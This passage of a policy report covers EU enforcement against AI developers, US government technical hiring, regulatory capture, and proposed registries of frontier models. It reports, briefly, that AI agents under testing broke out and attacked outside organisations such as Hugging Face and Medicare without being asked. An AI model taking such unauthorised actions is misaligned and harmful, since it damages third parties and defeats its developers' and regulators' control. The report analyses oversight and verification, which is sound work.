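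The Commission rejects their reading. Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, another official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they will apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face. On either account, the Act would start to apply only after something had gone wrong.

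People familiar with the planned proceedings also told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks connected with the development of their models. This seems a better basis for a case, because the duty exists before any escape and doesn't depend on how much damage an agent does. The Act also requires developers to notify the Commission of a model still in development, which suggests that its duties are meant to begin before release. A developer could reply that Article 55 applies only to models it goes on to sell.

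The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The agents were acting on the internet, but the exception seems not to apply because nobody intended them to attack Hugging Face.

The exclusion covers work done before a model goes on the market, so a developer could hardly rely on it for a model it was already selling in the EU. How much of the dispute matters may therefore depend on the answer to the Office's November question about which models caused the incidents.

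So far the dispute has not stopped the Office from getting answers. In August it asked developers how they contain their models, and they replied without a court ruling on the exclusion. But a company would have a much stronger reason to contest a fine of 3% of its turnover than a questionnaire. If the companies won the dispute, the Office might still receive information about testing, but it would have to rely on companies volunteering it, as the British institute does.

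### The months it took to test Mythos

Britain's institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos within a week of the model's announcement in April 2026. The EU took months to test it, AFP reported. By June, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. According to China Daily (2026), Anthropic then suspended access to two of its most powerful models on the orders of the US Commerce Department, affecting users in Europe and elsewhere.

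The Office couldn't use Article 92 for much of this time, so the delay doesn't show that the article failed. The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and the detailed rules on model access followed eight days later. The Commission was still building secure environments in September to test the most advanced models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Even with a legal right of access, a regulator needs somewhere safe to run a dangerous model.

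An EU official admitted to AFP that the problem could recur, even though Virkkunen had told parliament that access would become mandatory in August. Article 92 binds Anthropic but not the US government. If the US government forbade Anthropic to share a model and the EU ordered it to, the company would have to disobey one of them, and it would probably rather pay a European fine than defy its own government on a matter of national security. Threatening to remove the model from the European market would have little force either, because the US order would already have removed it. The Office's leverage over a model depends largely on whether the developer wants to sell it in Europe.

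The same official said that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because it depends on American technology, and that building its own technology would give it more influence. Benifei wants a publicly funded "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. A European frontier model would reduce that dependence and give the Office's staff a model to practise on, but they would still need cooperation from Anthropic and the US government to find out what the successor to Mythos can do.

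## Recruiting and training technical staff across the US government

The EU AI Office struggles to hire a few dozen specialists. The US government has a similar problem on a larger scale. Congress and many agencies need people who understand frontier models, and the main bills would give new powers over those models to offices other than CAISI. The US government has run two recruitment drives since 2023.

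President Biden started the first, the National AI Talent Surge, with an executive order on 30 October 2023. Six months later, the White House's AI and Tech Talent Task Force reported in *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) that AI-related applications to the government's technology fellowships rose by an average of 288% in the month after the order. By the end of March 2024, agencies had hired more than 150 people directly, and the fellowships had brought in another 22. Agencies planned to hire over 500 more by September 2025, and said they required a further 350 to meet existing needs.

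The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, later put the total for the first year at over 250 "AI practitioners" (OPM (2024)). It is unclear how many of them could have judged a developer's test report. The task force's count covered "AI and AI-enabling" jobs, which included lawyers, recruiters and programme managers. The drive was meant to support research and agencies' use of AI as well as regulation, and the task force broke down its figures by hiring route, not by what people were hired to do. The Defense Department, which the task force left out of its total, planned to hire over 9,000 people by 2025, so agencies were probably using a very broad definition of an AI job.

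### Faster hiring, but little extra pay

OPM made hiring quicker in two ways. It gave agencies "direct hire" authority for AI posts in six occupations, such as computer scientist and data scientist, which let them skip the usual rating and ranking of candidates. About 30% of AI job advertisements used this authority, and the Department of Homeland Security used it to recruit a 50-person AI Corps. OPM also let agencies make temporary appointments of up to four years and modify the usual qualifications.

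Agencies can also borrow experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which the task force called an "excellent, but underutilized" way to bring in people from universities, non-profits and state and local governments. That list doesn't include AI companies, where most people with experience of frontier models work.

The hiring drive did less about pay, and the task force admitted that government "cannot match private sector compensation" for technical roles. OPM told agencies how to use the incentives they already had and asked Congress to raise the limits on special salary rates and student-loan repayments. The British institute, by contrast, could roughly double a researcher's base salary with a single allowance.

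The task force surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, and about half said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI. The sample is small, but the result suggests that hiring alone would not have enabled agencies to test models.

### After the 2025 cuts

President Trump revoked Biden's order soon after taking office in January 2025, but his administration kept some of what the order had set up, including chief AI officers at agencies, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. It then began cutting the federal workforce. By April, most of the more than 200 AI experts hired under Biden had gone, according to former officials cited in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025). The Independent reports that Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who said she had helped hire about 250 of them,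 estimated that only about 10% remained.

Quirarte's figure is one person's estimate, and the other accounts also come from officials of the previous administration. But there is good reason to believe the losses were heavy. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* notes that many recent AI hires were still on probation when the cuts began in February 2025, which made them much easier to dismiss.

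The wider technical workforce also shrank, with about 20,000 technology workers leaving the government in 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reports that only about 450 of them were laid off, while many others retired, resigned or accepted an offer to leave. The email making that offer warned staff that their jobs might not be safe, so not all of these departures were voluntary in the ordinary sense.

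One research group at the Internal Revenue Service lost 63 employees who had worked at least part-time on AI, according to a government audit described in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*. The agency had 126 AI applications in use and had not identified which skills it lacked.

### The US Tech Force

In December 2025 the Trump administration began hiring again through the US Tech Force, which recruits early-career engineers and data specialists for two-year terms. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) tests and screens the applicants centrally, then offers them to agencies. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, hoped to have a first group of 1,000 as early as the end of March 2026.

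Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported that Tech Force had hired up to 200 people by mid-May, but only 10 had started work. The number at work rose to about 60 in June and about 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). If it kept up its June-to-November pace, the programme would reach 1,000 around May 2027, more than a year late. Even then, it would have replaced only about 5% of the technology workers who left in 2025.

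Kupor blamed part of the delay on confusion among agencies' personnel staff about which hiring rules applied. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security-approval programme for cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that the federal hiring preference for veterans had made recruitment harder. His agency temporarily put him on leave after the post.

The government already had a programme for the same kind of recruit, the US Digital Corps. The two pay very differently.

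| | US Digital Corps | US Tech Force |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pay (May 2026) | $86,000 in Washington | $150,000–200,000 |
| Federal grade | GS-9 | GS-14 |
| Length | Two years | Two years |
| Afterwards | Designed to lead to a permanent federal job | No expectation of staying |
| Size | 70 fellows in the 2024 class | About 500 at work in November 2026 |

The top Tech Force salary is slightly higher than what the British institute pays its most senior technical grade (about $193,000), and it goes to people who may have just left university. A person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lack the experience usual at GS-14, and that how their colleagues would react was an open question. The pay makes the programme much more competitive for junior engineers, but does less to attract people who have trained or tested frontier models, because AI companies can offer them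 stock as well as higher salaries.

The Digital Corps' class size comes from the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. By May 2026, the Corps had taken in no new class since Trump returned to office. That July it graduated its largest class yet, and Kupor said at the ceremony that "this government has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The graduates must have joined under Biden, and the government had stopped recruiting new classes to follow them.

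The US government set up Tech Force to modernise its own technology. OPM, for instance, planned to have its recruits look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance. Agencies need this work done, but it gives recruits little practice in evaluating frontier models.

About 40 firms, including Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, also help run the programme by training recruits and lending managers to the government. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names OpenAI and Meta among the partners. In March the Justice Department approved a plan that lets these managers keep their deferred compensation (pay their company has promised for later) while they work for the government. Some would otherwise have to give up a great deal of money to take part. But a manager with deferred pay from an AI company still has a stake in that company's success. That stake matters much more if she is advising on whether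 her employer's next model is safe to release than if she is rebuilding a housing database.

### Expertise in Congress

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 as its own source of technical advice and closed it in 1995, during Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, the heads of congressional committees requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the results. The OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years, ranging from quick reactions to analyses that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

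The OTA cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. By comparison, four AI developers (Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, though not all of it concerned AI. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. It would also have to suit a Congress in which committees matter less than they did in the 1990s.

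The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, took on part of the mission of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 2019. Its science and technology team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls this "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Germany kept its equivalent of the OTA and had a parliamentary study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT's launch. Getting studies that quickly would help members of Congress understand a bill while they can still amend it, though no such office could analyse test results that developers don't share.

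Fellowships now fill some of the gap. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains mid-career congressional and administration staff and co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Fellows and trained staff are supposed to know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. For the invented test report, a fellow might suggest that a senator use a hearing to ask about the single attempts.

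Private donors and technology companies fund many of these fellowships, and critics complain that too many have links to the industry. Kosar thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, especially if fellows stay in government, but he asks why Congress relies on outsiders when it could hire experts itself. Part of the answer is that many voters believe Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to argue for more.

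### Where chief AI officers go next

Little evidence exists on how often AI officials leave for companies they might have favoured in office, but Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* looked at 27 people who had been chief AI officer at a federal agency. It found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers, which suggests that people from industry tend to return to it and career officials tend to stay in public service.

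A sample of 27 is too small to give precise percentages. If 9 of them had gone to technology companies, for example, the share among similar officials could plausibly be anywhere from just under 20% to just over 50%, even assuming the 27 were typical.

Chief AI officers are also a poor guide to what model testers would do. They mainly oversee how their own agency uses AI, and many also hold another post, such as chief information officer or chief data officer. FedScoop reports that one acting chief AI officer at the health department was a Yale undergraduate when he got the job. OpenAI has much more reason to recruit a tester who has spent two years breaking its models' safeguards than to recruit a chief AI officer. Career histories also can't show whether an official went easy on a future employer while in office, which is the behaviour that matters for oversight.

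### Can rules prevent capture without driving experts away?

*Law Proofing the Future* quotes the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This is called regulatory capture, and it can happen without bribery. An official may have learned everything she knows about AI at one company, still own its shares, or want a job there next year.

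Governments can't simply avoid such people, because few others understand frontier models. *Law Proofing the Future* treats regulatory capture as one reason to pass fewer technology-specific laws and rely more on general law, such as liability for harm. Companies would then have fewer specialised rules to shape. But a court deciding whether a developer had been careless would also need experts to explain the developer's tests, and many of those experts would come from the same companies.

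**Cooling-off periods** bar officials from joining a company they have overseen until some time has passed. They directly address the risk that officials will favor a company they hope to join, but they also act as a pay cut. If a tester who earns $200,000 in government could earn $500,000 at a developer, having to spend a year in another $200,000 job first costs her $300,000. That is $150,000 a year over a two-year government stint, or three-quarters of her salary, but only $50,000 a year over six years. Cooling-off periods therefore suit long careers better than the two-year terms Tech Force relies on. The government could instead pay her to wait, and six months on full salary would add 25% to the salary cost of a two-year stint.

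A narrower conflict-of-interest rule would keep a government evaluator from testing the models of a company she used to work for or is negotiating a job with. This would deter fewer applicants, but it would exclude her from the cases she knows best. One compromise is to let her explain to colleagues how her former employer runs its tests, while someone else tests the model and signs the report.

Disclosing who funds fellows is cheaper and should put off few candidates. If a senator knows that an AI developer funds the fellow drafting the senator's bill on model testing, the senator can ask someone else to check the draft. This helps only if the senator has another expert to ask, which is a reason to have something like the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Disclosure also doesn't reveal where a fellow hopes to work later.

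Training career officials would reduce the need for outsiders. OPM reported in 2024 that it had given nearly 18,000 federal employees an introduction to AI in 14 sessions, or almost 1,300 people per session. Classes that large can teach officials to ask better questions, but can hardly teach them to run a serious evaluation. They would need to work alongside experienced testers to learn that. The government would then have to keep them, and a Brookings fellow writing in TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI* says that limited prospects for promotion make technologists hard to retain.

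The objection that strict ethics rules shrink the supply of experts is much stronger for some jobs than for others. Plenty of people seem to want junior posts. MeriTalk reports that about 11,000 technologists have registered an interest in government work with one organisation, the Tech Talent Project, and that applications to another programme grew from 250 for its first 20 places to 3,000 two rounds later. Losing some of these applicants to stricter rules would do little harm. Experienced frontier-model researchers are much scarcer, and an agency that needs three may not be able to do without any of them, but their ties to developers also matter most. It makes sense to pay these researchers through a cooling-off period and to apply light rules to engineers who never deal with a developer's models.

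Ethics rules may not be the main deterrent. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, says candidates take other jobs while they wait for federal hiring and security checks, and suggests that agencies ask whether they could hire an interested person within two months. Applicants also know that most of the AI experts who joined under Biden were gone within months of a change of president, and that the White House removed a CAISI director after four days. For someone deciding whether to leave a developer, the risk of losing a government job that quickly could easily matter more than a year's wait after leaving it.

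## Model registry proposals: what they would record and reveal

Most of the information that government technical staff get from AI developers comes in reports that each company writes in its own way. A registry would require every frontier model developer to submit the same types of information in the same format. China already runs registries of algorithms and AI services, and New York has adopted a filing requirement for large developers, but the most detailed plans for a registry of frontier models are still proposals.

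*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) was an early registry proposal, written by a University of Toronto professor, a former California Supreme Court justice and a technology publisher. They observed that governments knew only what AI companies chose to tell them, and that even the companies could only guess what their rivals were building. They wanted developers to register any model that exceeded a threshold set slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data.

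Hadfield and her co-authors would also make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. Penalties for deceptive entries would include removal from the registry, and the ban would then take the model off the market. The Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the registry at first, perhaps under existing export-control law. Registering would not oblige a developer to meet any safety standard.

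They expected registration to separate scrupulous companies from the rest, because a company that refused to register would attract attention. That may expose companies that refuse, but a company that registers and lies would look as scrupulous as an honest one.

### The 2024 design

Hadfield and three other researchers worked out the details a year later, in collaboration with Cuéllar and O'Reilly. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, suggest that a developer should have to register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

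- The developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- The developer trained it on at least 10^14 tokens. A token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of a word.
- It uses at least 10^12 active parameters. Parameters are essentially a model's weights, and some models use only a small fraction of theirs for any one token.
- The developer used at least 10^23 FLOP, and the model either trained mainly on data about a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has shown that it makes work in that field easier.

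They picked these numbers to leave out every model released before January 2024 and to catch the next generation.

Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public. McKernon and colleagues considered an earlier deadline, like the one for American pesticide makers, who must register a product before they start manufacturing it. They decided against it for now because early entries would be less accurate and developers train many models they never release. They accept that a model can do harm before release. The break-ins of 2026 happened during training and testing, so some of the models responsible might not have been in such a registry.

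Developers could group similar models into a family. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's most capable version by a set margin, for example 20% more compute. If each update became the new baseline, however, four successive increases of 19% would double the compute without requiring a full entry. Measuring every increase from the last full entry would prevent this. Developers would also have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

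| Field | What the developer enters | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, address, emergency contact | |
| Openness | Whether users can get the weights, training data or source code | |
| Size | Total parameters, and the average number active | Total accurate to within 10% |
| Compute | FLOP used in training, including fine-tuning and other later training | Accurate to within 10% |
| Training data | Number of tokens, and types of data chosen from a list | Number accurate to within 5%; no sources or copyright status |
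| Architecture | General type, number and types of layers, unusual features | No exact configuration |
| Hardware | Combined speed of the computing clusters; ideally the number and make of chips | No locations |
| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and code | |
| Evaluations | Types of test, methods and results, task by task where possible | Only tests the developer chose to run |
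| Functions | What the model does, in a few plain sentences | |
| Monitoring after release | What the developer watches for, and what makes it respond | |

The evaluations field would give officials the most information about danger, but it also leaves developers the most discretion over what to report. McKernon and colleagues don't require any particular test, because they think the science is too young. The developer in the invented test report would have to enter the 14 successes of the version that never refuses, since it had run that test, but a developer that had never tested such a version would have nothing to enter.

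The design also requires only a brief description of each test's method, so an entry could omit that the model got one attempt per task. Separate fields for the number of attempts and the version tested would easily fix this.

Only approved officials could read the entries. The public could check only whether a particular model was registered.

McKernon and colleagues would rely mainly on customers for enforcement. A company that used a model above the thresholds would have to check that its developer had registered it, much as American pharmacies must check that a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. This should work well between businesses, because a phone maker, for example, won't want to risk a fine over a developer's failure to register. It wouldn't work for models that developers use only internally, since those have no customers. Developers who broke the rules would also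 face fines, probably set as a percentage of annual turnover.

### Reports on training runs and incidents

A registry entry describes a finished model, but officials also need to know what happens before and after it is filed. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell the government about current and upcoming training runs, including the compute, data and training objectives. Developers would also report evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as deception, and incidents, including near misses. In cybersecurity, they would report any case of someone using a model to break into a network. An agent that breaks in without being asked to, as OpenAI's did at Medicare, belongs in the same category, although the wording would need to cover it explicitly.

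Kolt and colleagues leave open when and how often developers should report. A half-yearly update like the one in the registry design would be far too slow for incidents. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in after finding it, and a duty to report twice a year could have allowed it several months. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months, but McKernon and colleagues thought these would burden developers constantly without giving officials much more information. A sensible rule would have developers update ordinary entries twice a year and report incidents within a set number of days.

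Only the government would receive details of how a company trains its models. Reports on risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute their own, so rivals could learn from each other's accidents. Anthropic's models had been breaching outside organisations since April 2026. If Anthropic had noticed early and shared a report, OpenAI might have checked its own test environment before July.

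Incident reports are more useful if officials can tell which model each one concerns. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that registration gives each system a name, so a regulator can see whether two reports are about the same system. The EU AI Office had to write to OpenAI and Anthropic in November to ask which models had caused their incidents.

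### What fixed fields add to written reports

If a registry form has separate boxes for total and active parameters, an official can quickly compare the sizes of different models. Without them, one developer might write that its model has 4 trillion parameters, another that its model "activates" 400 billion, and a third that its model is about the same size as the developer's previous model. The first two models might be the same size, because a model with 4 trillion parameters may use only a tenth of them at a time.

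Software can also check each form as it comes in, flagging a number ten times larger than last year's or two numbers that can't both be right. After a few years of entries, officials could plot how quickly training compute is growing across the industry, including at companies that publish nothing, and estimate when models will reach a worrying level of capability.

Fixed fields also make omissions easier to see. Noticing what a well-written report leaves out usually takes an expert, but a clerk can spot an empty field. If the form had included a field for the number of tasks the unrestricted version completed, the developer in the invented example would have had to enter 14, leave the field blank or enter a false number. A blank would be noticed, and a false number is easier to punish than an omission from a written report.

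A registry depends on everyone interpreting its form the same way. In 2020 a presidential order told American federal agencies to publish lists of the AI they used. Guha and colleagues report that at most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI published a list, and that the lists were dramatically inconsistent. Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial-recognition system. The agencies had very different ideas of what counted as AI. A registry based on FLOP avoids disagreement over what counts as AI, but not over which operations count as training.

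The EU's documentation form also has fixed fields, but officials see it only on request, so they can't use it to identify which company they should ask.

### Checking one entry with arithmetic

Some registry fields constrain each other. A standard rule of thumb for training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. To predict each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as many operations, so the total is about six per parameter per token.

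Say a developer reports 4×10^11 active parameters and 5×10^13 training tokens. Then

C ≈ 6 × (4×10^11) × (5×10^13) = 1.2×10^26 FLOP.

The developer has to register this model because of its compute, even though it falls short of the thresholds for parameters and for tokens.

The developer also reports using 50,000 chips, each delivering about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second after allowing for time spent waiting for data. Together the chips deliver 2×10^19 FLOP per second, so training should take 6 million seconds, or about 70 days.

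If the registry recorded that the run lasted 140 days, the chips could have performed 2.4×10^26 FLOP in that time. About 1.2×10^26 FLOP would be unexplained, enough to train the whole model a second time. McKernon and colleagues do not ask for the length of the run, so their form would need one more field.

Rounding can't account for all 70 extra days. McKernon and colleagues allow an error of 10% in total parameters and 5% in tokens. If the same 10% applied to active parameters, the true compute could be at most about 17% higher than the estimate, which would add 12 days and leave 58 unexplained.

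| Possible explanation | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| Many chips broke down or stood idle | Maintenance and usage logs |
| The run failed and the developer restarted it from an earlier saved copy | Restart log and saved copies |
| The developer gave the model further training by reinforcement learning | Number of practice tasks and of tokens the model produced |
| The chips also generated artificial training data | Logs of the data-generation jobs |
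| The company used the same chips for experiments or for serving customers | Schedule of jobs on the cluster |
| The developer understated the parameters or tokens | The model files and the counts of training data |
| The developer trained a second model and did not register it | Saved copies of that model |

The first five explanations are innocent, and the sixth could be a mistake or a lie. The last might be legal under the 2024 design if the second model is still unreleased, but a regulator would want to know about it.

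The regulator should then ask what the chips were doing on each of the 140 days, and request the cluster's job log. If it asked only whether the developer had trained another model, the developer could simply answer no. A false log would be harder to produce, because its thousands of entries have to agree with each other and with the company's other records. To check that they do, the agency needs someone who can read the log.

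### What the formula misses

Reinforcement learning is the biggest gap in the 6ND estimate. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, such as maths problems, and the developer strengthens whatever led to good answers. Producing the attempts takes a lot of computing, which 6ND omits if D covers only the original training data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that people once expected post-training, the training after the initial phase, to use only about 1% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated 10 to 20%, and many expected the share to rise. At 20%, the total in the example would be 1.5×10^26 FLOP and the run would last 17 days longer. Post-training would have to use half of the total compute to explain all 70 extra days, which is well above the 2025 estimates but no longer seems absurd.

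The compute field helps here because McKernon and colleagues want it to include later training. If reinforcement learning is the explanation, the developer should have entered about 2.4×10^26 FLOP. If it instead entered 1.2×10^26 FLOP, its entries are inconsistent and at least one needs correcting.

The check also depends on the speed of the chips. If each chip had delivered 2×10^14 useful FLOP per second, the run would have taken about 140 days and nothing would be missing. A developer could therefore hide a second model by halving the speed it reports. The make of chip is worth requiring because a specialist who knew it could often tell whether the lower figure was believable. McKernon and colleagues recommend recording the make, but less strongly than the cluster's speed.

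A developer could also report 70 days. Checking the arithmetic exposes entries that contradict each other, but it can't expose false entries that are consistent. To detect those, officials need a record that someone else holds. Kolt and colleagues suggest in their cybersecurity appendix that developers list the cloud providers and data centres they used for training. Officials could then ask the provider how long the developer had rented the chips.

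### Would a registry cost too much or leak secrets?

Companies object that filling out forms takes staff away from research. McKernon and colleagues reply that a registry should mostly require facts developers already have, and that grouping models into families would spare them most of the repetition. Guha and colleagues worry more about small companies and open-source researchers, who can't absorb paperwork as easily as large companies can. Much of what the public knows about large models comes from open research.

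The worry is much stronger for the 10^23 FLOP threshold, which applies to models in dangerous fields, than for the other three. At an assumed $3 an hour for a chip like those in the example, 10^23 FLOP costs about $210,000, which a university biology laboratory could afford. 10^26 FLOP costs about $210 million, and a company that can spend that much can handle the paperwork. Officials might most want entries for the models in dangerous fields, so a shorter form seems a better answer than an exemption.

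The second objection is that a registry would put every leading developer's secrets in one place, where they could be stolen. McKernon and colleagues take this risk seriously, citing the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. They propose limiting what the registry collects. It would hold no weights, training data or data-centre locations, and only an outline of each model's architecture.

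This protects the models, but not all the other information a thief would want. In the evaluations field, developers would be asked to summarise successful attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and a detailed summary would also serve as instructions for doing so. The registry could hold only the scores, while developers kept the details on their own premises for officials to read there.

Kolt and colleagues suggest sending different facts to different agencies, such as biological results to a biosecurity agency. A thief who broke into one agency would then find less, but Guha and colleagues warn that spreading registries over several agencies makes wider trends harder to see. The fields for size, compute, data and hardware should stay together either way, because the arithmetic requires all of them.

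### Should companies register instead of models?

A compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At the faster rate, matching the performance of a model that took 10^26 FLOP in September 2024 would take about 1.25×10^25 two years later, and the developer would no longer have to register the model. The leading companies also keep using more compute, so in time even their unremarkable models will pass the 10^26 threshold.

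McKernon and colleagues would adjust the thresholds continually, and replace or supplement them with capability tests once good ones exist. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that adjustment is enough, because training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. They cite o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many frontier models at coding and maths, but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

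Training compute is hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, whether to count the same stretch of training twice if a run failed and restarted, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. American states might decide differently, so the same model could be above the compute threshold in one state and below it in another.

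Companies would also have a reason to pick whichever answer kept them out of the registry. In the worked example, leaving out 17% of the tokens would bring the estimate below 10^26 FLOP. The developer would then file nothing, and officials would have no entry to check.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore apply the law to companies, covering any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or on computing. They think five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so the list of covered companies would be short and fairly stable. The rules could then also cover risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as the theft of a company's research secrets or sabotage by an employee. Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after co-writing the paper, which does not represent government policy.

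This is a good argument about who should have to register, but a weaker one about what registrants should report. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements might focus on the properties of models. A company above the spending limit could file one entry for itself and one for each of its significant models, including those it uses only internally. That would remove most of the advantage of keeping a model just under a threshold and cover the unreleased models that the 2024 design leaves out.

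It would also improve the arithmetic check. Running all year, the 50,000 chips in the example could perform about 6.3×10^26 FLOP. The company would report how much of this capacity went to each model, to experiments and to serving customers, and how much sat idle. To conceal an unregistered model, it would then have to attribute that model's compute to something else in the breakdown.

However, a spending limit would miss the biology laboratory with $210,000, which McKernon and colleagues' separate threshold for dangerous fields would cover. The two approaches therefore work better together.

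### Can an agency tell whether an entry is true?

Guha and colleagues make the most serious case against relying on what companies report. One of them, Cuéllar, also co-wrote the 2023 proposal, so he presumably understands it. The three proposals above are not independent endorsements of one another, because Hadfield co-wrote all of them.

Guha and colleagues distinguish disclosure, where a company informs the public, from registration, where it informs the government. The company does the work of disclosure, but officials have to know what to ask for, and someone has to check whether the answers are true. That takes auditors, inspectors or whistleblowers, which are expensive and which disclosure was supposed to make unnecessary. Guha and colleagues conclude that disclosures about AI may fail if nobody can verify them. They say the same of registration, since some claims about a model can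 be checked only through an in-depth audit.

Guha and colleagues' best example is food labels. American regulators stopped testing random samples of food, and in 1994 the government's auditors concluded that the accuracy of the nutrition information on about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. The problem should be worse for AI, because it is much harder to measure whether a developer's security would stop a determined thief than to measure the salt in a biscuit. Guha and colleagues also point to widespread breaches of the reporting rules for clinical trials.

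Some evidence points the other way. One study found that hedge funds misreported less after they had to register. Another study, of accounting rules, found benefits mainly in places that had also stepped up enforcement. A plausible explanation for the difference is that hedge funds' sophisticated investors did some of the regulator's work, since they could read a filing, doubt it and take their money elsewhere.

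Keeping an AI registry confidential would protect developers from theft, but it would also mean that no investors, analysts or journalists read the entries, so a false one would survive unless the agency itself caught it. Kolt and colleagues' plan to send information on risks and safeguards to independent experts would help, because some outside readers could then tell the agency when a result looked wrong.

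An agency can also verify some registry fields more easily than others. It can check a model's size, compute, data and hardware against each other and against a cloud provider's records. To check an evaluation, it has to rerun the test, which requires access to the model and staff who know how to run it, and to check security, it has to carry out an inspection. An agency with neither the EU AI Office's legal powers nor CAISI's specialists would be least able to verify evaluations and security, the fields that matter most.

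Fines alone won't prevent false entries. If a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined 3%, or $600 million, for a false entry, and the agency caught one false entry in ten, the expected fine would be $60 million. The company would profit from lying if it stood to gain more than that by releasing a major model a month early and didn't care about its reputation. Raising the chance of detection to one in two would raise the expected fine to $300 million. Random audits of entries would help make detection more likely, and Kolt and colleagues suggest that auditors approved by the regulator could carry them out.

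Guha and colleagues also propose a remedy for selective reporting, taken from clinical trials. Developers would register their safety tests before running them, including the data, measures and procedure. The developer in the invented report would have had to declare the test on the unrestricted version in advance, so it could not have dropped the test without anyone noticing after seeing the 14 successes. It could still run the test privately first and register it only if it liked the result, but it would then have to hide a test deliberately.

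Unverified entries still have some value, because they give the regulator a dated statement to compare with the truth if a whistleblower or a break-in later reveals it. The danger is false assurance, as Guha and colleagues note of disclosure. A minister who hears that a model is registered may assume that somebody has checked it. The registry could reduce this risk by marking each field as verified or unverified.

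Guha and colleagues think registration is most useful when it informs a particular government decision. A small agency constantly has to decide which model to examine next, and a registry can help with that even if some entries are false. If an entry leaves 1.2×10^26 FLOP unaccounted for, the agency has a good reason to start with that company.

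## Reporting and registration laws in the United States

The US government nearly collected much of the information that a registry of frontier models would hold. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require developers to report on their most powerful models. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

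A developer had to describe its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from interference. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how it kept them safe, and what its tests for dangerous behaviour had found. Separately, any company with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, the equivalent of about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15, had to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

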